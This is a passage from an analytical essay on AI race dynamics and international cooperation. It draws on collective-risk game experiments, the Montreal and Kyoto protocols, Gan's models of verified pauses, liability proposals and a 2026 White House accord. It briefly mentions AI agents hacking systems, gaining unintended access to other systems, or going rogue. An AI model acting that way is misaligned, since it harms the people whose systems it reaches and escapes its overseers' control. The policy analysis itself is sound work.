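The payoffs explain the difference. After some cheap early cuts, each further unit cost the player who paid for it €1 and returned 5 cents to every member of the group. When the threshold was known and the group was exactly on course to meet it, a player who withheld one unit saved 95 cents but lost €15 in the resulting catastrophe. When the threshold was uncertain, one more unit reduced the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each player. This turned a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who paid €1 got back only 20 cents, although the ten players together got back €2.

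Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect, and uncertainty about the threshold does not always have it. With these payoffs, a player should pay for one more unit if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 units. Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014) and found that groups often avoided catastrophe when the range was small, but almost never when it was large. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate even less when there is no threshold than when there is a very uncertain one.

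AI is closer to the uncertain version of the game. Nobody knows how capable a system would have to be before people lost control of it, so neither the US nor the Chinese government can tell whether one more month of restraint would prevent that. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have an easier problem because they know the safety threshold. Research that narrowed the range of plausible danger levels could therefore help governments cooperate even if they became no more patient.

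### Uncertainty about the deadline

In *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) kept the target fixed and made the deadline uncertain. University students in Brussels played the game that Milinski and colleagues had designed, with a 90 percent risk of loss but no mention of climate change. There were three versions, each lasting ten rounds on average. The first always ended after round ten, the second could end after any round from the eighth onwards, and the third after any round from the sixth onwards.

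About two-thirds of the 12 groups with a fixed deadline reached the target. The 14 groups with a mildly uncertain deadline did roughly as well, and the 15 groups with the most uncertain deadline did worse. That drop may be partly chance, since the researchers' model of how strategies spread predicts no significant change in success.

Uncertainty about the deadline had a clearer effect on when people gave, and players who faced it gave more in the early rounds. Giving early made sense because in the third version the game had a 59 percent chance of ending before round ten, and a group that wanted to be certain of success had to raise 20 units a round instead of 12. Some players gave much more than their share and others much less. In the successful groups, players tended to give more when the others had given more in the previous round.

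Disagreement about when AGI will arrive could therefore encourage early action, as long as governments accept that it might arrive soon. But a player who pays early in this game risks only money, while a state that slows down early also risks falling behind.

In these experiments, uncertainty about where the danger begins did far more damage than a seven-week delay. They don't show what a ten-year delay would do, because no experimenter has made the same people wait that long for their own reward.

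Students playing for €40 are also poor stand-ins for states. Governments have much more to lose, deal with each other for years and can punish a partner that cheats. Jacquet thinks her groups would probably have cooperated more if members could have punished one another or had reputations to protect. On the other hand, the collective-risk game has no winner. When researchers added competition, groups reached the target somewhat less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. It is hard to infer much from this about a race in which the loser may fear for its security.

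### Patience among policymakers

Leaders may also reason differently from students, and *Elite Decisionmaking and International Law* warns against drawing conclusions about elites from studies of other people. In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014) studied 509 students at a Californian university and 92 members of the American policy and business elite, including former members of Congress, trade negotiators and senior executives.

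Each participant made twenty choices between $100 within thirty days and a larger sum within sixty days. The researchers measured patience by how often participants chose to wait. A number-guessing game then measured how well they anticipated other people's reasoning. Finally, they said how likely they would be to join a trade agreement that would bring some of its benefits only later. About half read that the agreement had an enforcement mechanism, and the others read that it had none.

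The elites were more patient than the students, but patience had no appreciable effect on willingness to join in either group. Among the students, enforcement raised the stated likelihood of joining by about 5 percentage points, while the best strategic reasoners were about 11 points more likely to join than those who showed no strategic reasoning. Hafner-Burton and colleagues suggest that strategic people are more willing to join because they realise their decision will encourage other countries to join.

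This result is some evidence against the argument from timing, which assumes that a more patient leader has more reason to cooperate. But it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The best estimate is that the most patient student would be about 3 percentage points more likely to join than the least patient, with a margin of error from about 3 points less likely to 9 points more likely. The agreement was also a weak test of patience, because the researchers did not tell participants that all its benefits would come late. And willingness to wait an extra month for $110 may not predict concern about a catastrophe twenty years away.

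Patience did affect how students wanted to negotiate. The more patient ones preferred to invite more countries, which meant larger potential benefits but more complicated talks. This is consistent with Fearon's argument that patient states can tolerate longer bargaining.

### The Montreal and Kyoto protocols

Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

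Ten years later, the Kyoto Protocol set limits on industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that would exempt developing countries or seriously harm the American economy. Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate for approval, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

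The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States made both decisions by comparing its own costs with its own benefits. The table gives the estimates he uses, in billions of dollars. The two treaties' figures use different price years, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Policy | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Net benefit |
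|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal cuts by the United States alone | 1,363 | 21 | 1,342 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto cuts by the United States alone | About 0 | 325 | −325 |

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the Montreal figures in 1988, and the Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers expected Kyoto to cost much less, between $7 billion and $12 billion a year around 2010, but it assumed that American companies could buy cheap emission cuts abroad, including in developing countries.

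The Montreal Protocol required governments to halve their use of CFCs by about 1998. The EPA expected the treaty to prevent more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165, many of them among people not yet born. The United States pressed reluctant European governments to accept deeper cuts, so a long wait for benefits is not enough by itself to stop a government from acting. But the decision took less patience than those dates suggest, because most of the cost was distant too. The EPA's cost estimate ran to 2075, with only about $2.7 billion due before 2000.

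The United States was a privileged group of one, in Olson's sense, because the benefit of acting alone was about 65 times the cost. Even after the EPA's discounting, the benefits would have had to arrive another 62 years later at a discount rate of 7 percent, or 30 years later at 15 percent, before acting alone stopped being worthwhile. The treaty added $2.2 trillion in benefits at no extra cost to the United States, because other countries would cut their emissions too.

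There is some evidence that these calculations influenced the decision. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that some Reagan administration officials opposed strong controls until a study by the Council of Economic Advisers found that the benefits far outweighed the costs. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 may also have made the danger seem more immediate, although scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused it.

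Delay may have mattered more for Kyoto, whose cost was about 27 times its benefit to the United States. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a loss 84 years away counts for about one twenty-seventh of its size. So if the climate damage Kyoto would have prevented was on average that far away, discounting could explain the whole gap. But the benefit was also small because much of the damage would have fallen on other countries and the treaty did not limit emissions from China or India.

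### Substitutes and trade measures

A rival explanation for Montreal's success is that CFCs were cheap to replace. DuPont, the largest producer, accepted the need for international limits in 1986 and could expect a treaty to create a market for more expensive substitutes. American companies also preferred a treaty to national rules that would bind them but not their foreign competitors. In 1997 there was no similarly cheap replacement for coal, oil and gas.

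This explanation is compatible with Sunstein's, since cheap substitutes kept the cost in the table to only $21 billion. Neither explains why almost every other country joined, when each could have benefited from the treaty without paying.

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett attributes this mainly to trade measures. Countries that joined the Montreal Protocol had to stop buying CFCs from countries that stayed out, and the treaty also allowed them to restrict products containing CFCs. Suppose joining costs a country 10, and each trading partner inside the treaty reduces an outsider's income by 1. With five partners inside, staying out is cheaper, but with fifteen it is cheaper to join. Each new member therefore increases the incentive for its remaining outside trading partners to join.

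A trade penalty is also immediate, so even a government that did not care about skin cancer in 2100 would want to protect its export markets in 1990. Developing countries had two further reasons to join. They could delay their cuts by ten years, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable trade measures. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30 percent in the next period. But it could escape this penalty by refusing a new target or leaving the treaty, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011.

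Two treaties that differ in so many ways are too few to measure how much timing contributed to either result. But Montreal shows that a government will accept early limits to prevent losses that are mostly decades away if the losses are large and preventing them costs little. A government that saw AI safety the same way would not need to be unusually patient to accept early limits.

Restraint in AI would be hard to achieve with so little sacrifice. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, but a state that delays a more capable model goes without that capability in the meantime. Neither treaty restrained a contest for military advantage. If the United States had cut CFCs unilaterally, it would have secured about 38 percent of the Montreal Protocol's benefits and lost little to its rivals, but a state that slows its AI unilaterally could fall behind. The protocol is a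 better guide to safety research that rivals share than to restraint.

Limits on AI development have more in common with Kyoto, whose greenhouse gas limits would have affected most of the economy. Senators worried that countries without limits would gain a competitive advantage and that factories and jobs would move to China. But a government in an AI race may instead fear that its rival will use the lead to dominate it.

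## Agreements that pay both sides early

Trade penalties gave countries an early reason to join the Montreal Protocol, and negotiators could try to build early rewards into an AI agreement too. A self-interested government cooperates if its effective stake S, the discounted loss that cooperation prevents, is greater than K, the race gains it gives up. A deal can therefore appeal to an impatient government by lowering K, by preventing more of the loss, or by preventing some losses that would come soon.

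### The early cost of verification

Verification makes the timing worse at first. Governments pay for inspections and lose speed immediately, while most of the safety benefit comes later.

In the earlier example, restraint cost 10 a year for five years and cut the risk of a loss of 1,000 by ten percentage points. Suppose a government expects cheating to halve that reduction, and inspections costing 10 today would restore the full ten points. The table shows how far off the catastrophe can be for cooperation to still be worthwhile.

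| | 3.5 percent discount rate | 15 percent discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| No inspections, some cheating | 3 years | 3 years |
| Inspections costing 10 today | 17 years | 6 years |
| No cheating and no need for inspections | 23 years | 8 years |

Both governments should pay for the inspections, but the impatient one gets much less for its money.

### How long a verified pause could last

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how long two countries could sustain a pause if both had to pay for monitoring. The model covers the same period of AI progress as Gan's race between companies. One country starts six months ahead. The other advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, so its speed is roughly

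a + δG

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap in capability and δ is the share of the gap that learning closes each month. In Gan's example δ is about 11 percent, and learning accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn as it gets closer, and has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own slower research. It therefore takes 12 months to catch up, although it is only six months behind.

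The leader could use those 12 months to pause alone. In Gan's simulation, that reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent in a full race to 29 percent. A 12-month mutual pause is hardly better, at 27 percent, but countries that pause together can do so for longer, and a 24-month mutual pause reduces the chance to 7 percent. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes the period. If the other country's development remains dangerous after that, a 24-month mutual pause leaves the chance at 79 percent.

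Each country would still be tempted to cheat. Gan gives both the same payoffs.

| Outcome for one country | Payoff before monitoring costs |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival responds too late | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

The governments first agree on a level of monitoring and pay for it up front. Each then decides whether to pause or to advance in secret. If inspectors discover a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get a payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because that country would get only 0.6 by waiting.

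Cheating doesn't pay if inspectors have at least a 32 percent chance of discovering it in time. A cheat would then have a 32 percent chance of getting 1.0 and a 68 percent chance of getting 3.2, which is worth 2.5 on average, the same as pausing. If inspectors make discoveries at a rate of m per month and a country has w months to respond, deterrence requires

m ≥ 0.383 / w

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause instead of a race, so neither will accept monitoring if m is above about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.9 months.

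The time to respond shrinks because a pause freezes capability but not the supply of chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Extra computing power has diminishing returns, so the speed of research at a given level of capability doubles every year. A secret programme that starts later in the pause closes the same gap faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 months after two years. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, at month 18.9, the drawbacks of enough monitoring to deter cheating would outweigh the pause's benefits for either country, even though the visible gap between them hasn't changed.

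| Version of the example | Catch-up time needed | Cooperation is supportable through |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 5.4 months | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.9 months | Month 10.9 |

Equal safety research helps by making cooperation safer. Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe during a mutual pause from 10 to 6.8 percent, which raises the payoff from pausing to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and both countries will pay more for monitoring. In the half-cost case, the agreement does not collapse at month 31.8, because a country that cheated after that point would not have time to catch up before the scheduled restart at month 36.

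Gan's main solution leaves out discounting, which would shorten these periods because governments pay for monitoring before they receive the payoffs. If every payoff arrived three years after that payment, cooperation would be supportable until about month 16 at a discount rate of 3.5 percent, but only until about month 5 at 15 percent. Paying for inspections in instalments would recover some of the lost time.

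The dates depend on several other assumptions:

- Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, and nobody has measured them.
- Inspectors never raise false alarms, and monitoring costs money without exposing military secrets.
- The follower wins a strategic advantage as soon as it passes the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, the leader would still finish the whole period first after its scheduled restart.
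- The follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If growing computing power shortens that time too, cooperation may last only until month 12.4.
- Both governments expect the other to comply. If each expects a race, they will race.

Believing that a race is more dangerous can, unexpectedly, delay cooperation. Gan's game assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race. If governments instead believed the simulation's figure of 80 percent, the leader would at first rather let a cheater win than restart such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart the race would become credible only after six months of safety research, and cooperation could be supported only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

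Rivals that are more evenly matched have less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement at the main monitoring cost. Gan applies the test to Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. In this model, a five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring or some limit on the growth of computing power.

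### Making second place worth more

Sharing the benefits of AI lowers K without changing the effective stake. In the RAND game, a payment from the winner to the loser reduces the first-mover advantage, A − B. With A at 100, B at 20 and the discounted loss at 15, racing was the better choice whatever the rival did. If the winner had to give the loser 20, the extra expected gain from racing alone would fall from 20 to 10, which is less than the discounted loss, so mutual restraint would be stable.

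One proposal is a windfall clause, a commitment to distribute the gains from AGI after somebody builds it. Tan calculates how much the loser must receive so that neither state deploys AGI earlier than is best for the two combined. With an investment of 10 and a loss of 1,000 to each state, the winner would have to give the loser about 47 percent of the prize if AGI has a 92 percent chance of being safe, and almost 50 percent if the chance is 10 percent.

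A state that wins the AI race might refuse to give its rival what it promised. With a decisive advantage, it could ignore the agreement, and the rival would have no way to enforce it. The promise is also worth little to a leader who expects to leave office before anyone wins.

Sharing interim gains avoids both problems, because each side can stop if the other breaks its word. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* describes making access to AI's benefits conditional on meeting common safety standards. *Sharing the AI Windfall* discusses Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, in which a coalition probably led by the United States would regulate AI at home, prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities and share benefits with its members. These ideas fit countries without leading AI companies better than they fit China, which is already a rival producer.

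An agreement that gave China advanced chips early would appeal to it, but the chips would also help it catch up with the leader, which in Gan's model leaves less time to respond to cheating. Sharing revenue or access to finished AI services would be safer, though a government that wants to be self-sufficient may value them less.

### Warnings and joint tests

With incident warnings and joint testing, cooperation also prevents losses that would come soon, and discounting barely reduces the weight of those losses. An impatient government may therefore refuse to act on a distant catastrophe but still want to know about a rogue AI agent that could reach its hospitals this month.

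The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September follows this logic and has a Cold War precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The agreement reduced the risk that either side would mistake an accident for an attack, without requiring them to give up any weapons.

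Joint testing is harder to separate from the race. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) warns that some safety measures may also advance capabilities. A method that makes an AI agent follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful to an army. Testers who show a rival how they found a dangerous skill may teach the rival to produce it. Governments could start with tests that reveal only whether a model passed, but the other side would have less reason to trust the result.

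### Short limits that governments can renew

Governments give up less under a six-month limit than under a five-year pause, so K is lower. The shorter limit also prevents less of the danger, so Δp falls unless governments keep renewing it. But a short limit needs less monitoring. In Gan's example, a follower that started cheating on the first day would need 12 months to catch up, so a six-month pause would end first, even if nobody noticed the cheating.

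Governments could renew the pause on the same basis at months 6, 12 and 18, because catching up would take 10.3, 8.6 and 7.1 months at those points. At month 24 it would take only 5.7 months, so another six-month renewal would be too long. Governments would also have to check before each renewal that neither side had already advanced, because a side that cheated undetected through several renewals would have had time to catch up. Inspections would therefore matter most at known dates, which might make them cheaper.

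Gan does not solve a game with repeated renewals, but suggests that renewals could make cooperation easier by giving each side future benefits to protect. However, they also give each side regular opportunities to leave. The nuclear test moratorium that began in late 1958 shows the danger. The United States first offered to stop for one year, and the American, Soviet and British pause lasted almost three. The Soviet Union then resumed with a large series of tests that it had prepared during the pause. An AI company could similarly prepare by buying chips. If its computing power doubled every six months, it would have four times as much after a year's pause and could advance much faster when the limit expired.

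Short limits also suit some impatient governments better than others. A leader with two years left in office may accept a six-month limit that prevents an accident next year. A government with present bias may reject the same limit because the sacrifice starts now, but sign a longer agreement that starts next year.

### Making developers pay sooner

Liability works on companies instead of governments. It increases L, the loss a developer expects to bear, and insurance can reduce t by making the developer pay premiums before any disaster. If there is a 1 percent chance each year of a $10 billion claim, an insurer needs to charge at least $100 million a year from the start, a cost that even an executive who looks only at this year's accounts will notice.

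*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) discusses strict liability for certain catastrophic harms, modelled on the rules for nuclear power. Under strict liability, a company pays for the damage even if it was careful. If the claims would bankrupt it, the rest of the industry could cover the remainder. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also favours strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, but would cap the liability and place it only on the developer. Scholars disagree about punitive damages. Limiting them would make the risk easier to insure, while the legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants to expand them so that a company pays for a near miss based on the catastrophe it risked.

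No court could collect damages after human extinction, so Tan proposes that developers post collateral before deploying AGI. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the collateral, whether or not harm followed. The collateral would have to equal twice the loss each state would suffer in a catastrophe to keep a state from deploying before doing so would benefit the two states combined. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much against global ruin, but finds that smaller amounts also help.

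With the numbers used earlier from Tan's model, a state that fears its rival will deploy AGI moves first after about two and a half months, when the chance of safety is 10 percent. If it had to post collateral that it would forfeit only if the system were unsafe, it would wait longer. Collateral of 100, which equals the prize and is a tenth of the loss to one state, would make it wait about nineteen months, until the chance of safety reached 55 percent.

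Liability is difficult to enforce between rivals. An American regulator can't collect from a Chinese laboratory, and neither government may want to penalise a company that is about to win the race for it. Strict rules in one country could even increase the danger. In Gan's two-country simulation, if the follower is ignored, a monthly ceiling on the leader's risk cuts the chance of a catastrophe from the leader's systems from 75 to 65 percent. But if the follower keeps racing, the ceiling raises the chance of a catastrophe anywhere from 80 to 97 percent. It slows the leader most when the leader's systems are most capable, which allows an equally capable but less careful rival to catch up. Liability that became more expensive as the danger grew might have the same effect unless both countries imposed it.

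### Whether cheap cooperation replaces costly cooperation

Measures that bring early benefits could make a later agreement less likely. Suppose a government values an incident channel at 5 and would have to give up 1 to get it, and values a pause at 13 but would have to give up 15. If it can choose them separately, it will accept the channel and refuse the pause. If its rival offers only both together, it will accept, because the package is worth 18 and requires giving up 16. Once they have agreed to the channel, the rival can no longer use it to get the pause accepted. Leaders can also present the channel as a success, and if it prevents visible accidents, voters may lose interest in anything stricter.

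Withholding the channel is risky, however, because both countries would suffer from the accidents it could have prevented. Neither could credibly threaten to go without it for long.

Supporters of early cooperation can reply that it builds the means to verify a later pause. Inspectors gain experience, companies learn to keep records that outsiders can check, and governments find out which reports they can trust. In Gan's example, this could make a pause possible. No agreement could start if monitoring initially cost twice as much as in the main case, but if a few years of joint work halved that cost, cooperation would be supportable through month 18.9.

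The reply is convincing only if the early work produces the tools needed to verify a pause. Inspectors would have to count chips and detect secret training, and neither a crisis hotline nor a test of a finished model does that. The nuclear precedent is encouraging but limited. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons about eight months after their 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war, so the easier deal did not replace the harder one. But they had negotiated both in the same talks, and satellites already allowed each side to count many of the other's missiles.

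### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an early test of these arguments, although it binds no government to a rival. Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. Each company promised four layers of oversight, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) and Business Standard's *US AI accord* describe:

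- internal controls on dangerous capabilities and on models that gain unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It also sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI.

The accord's timing would suit an impatient government. It addresses hacking by AI agents, which has already happened, and slows the companies only slightly. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

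Gan uses the model of three racing companies to estimate how much such oversight could achieve. If it led every company to raise the share of computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. But the companies would also increase the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. With the same share for safety and a common limit on capability research, the chance would fall to about 4 percent. The exact figures deserve little weight, partly because companies that used all their computing power for research would have none left for customers. The underlying reasoning is more robust, because safer systems do not remove a company's incentive to finish first.

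The accord could still help with verification. External auditors will gain access to companies that have mostly tested their own models, and the signatories plan to meet regularly to develop standards. But Business Standard notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, and Gan adds that companies don't have to publish the results. China also couldn't learn from an audit of safety controls how much computing power an American company was using to train its next model.

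So far, the accord fits the worry about easy cooperation better than it fits the reply to that worry. It would do more to prepare for a pause if auditors also recorded the computing power used in training, in a form that another government could check. Its text would allow the four layers to become law, but that alone would still let each company choose its own speed.
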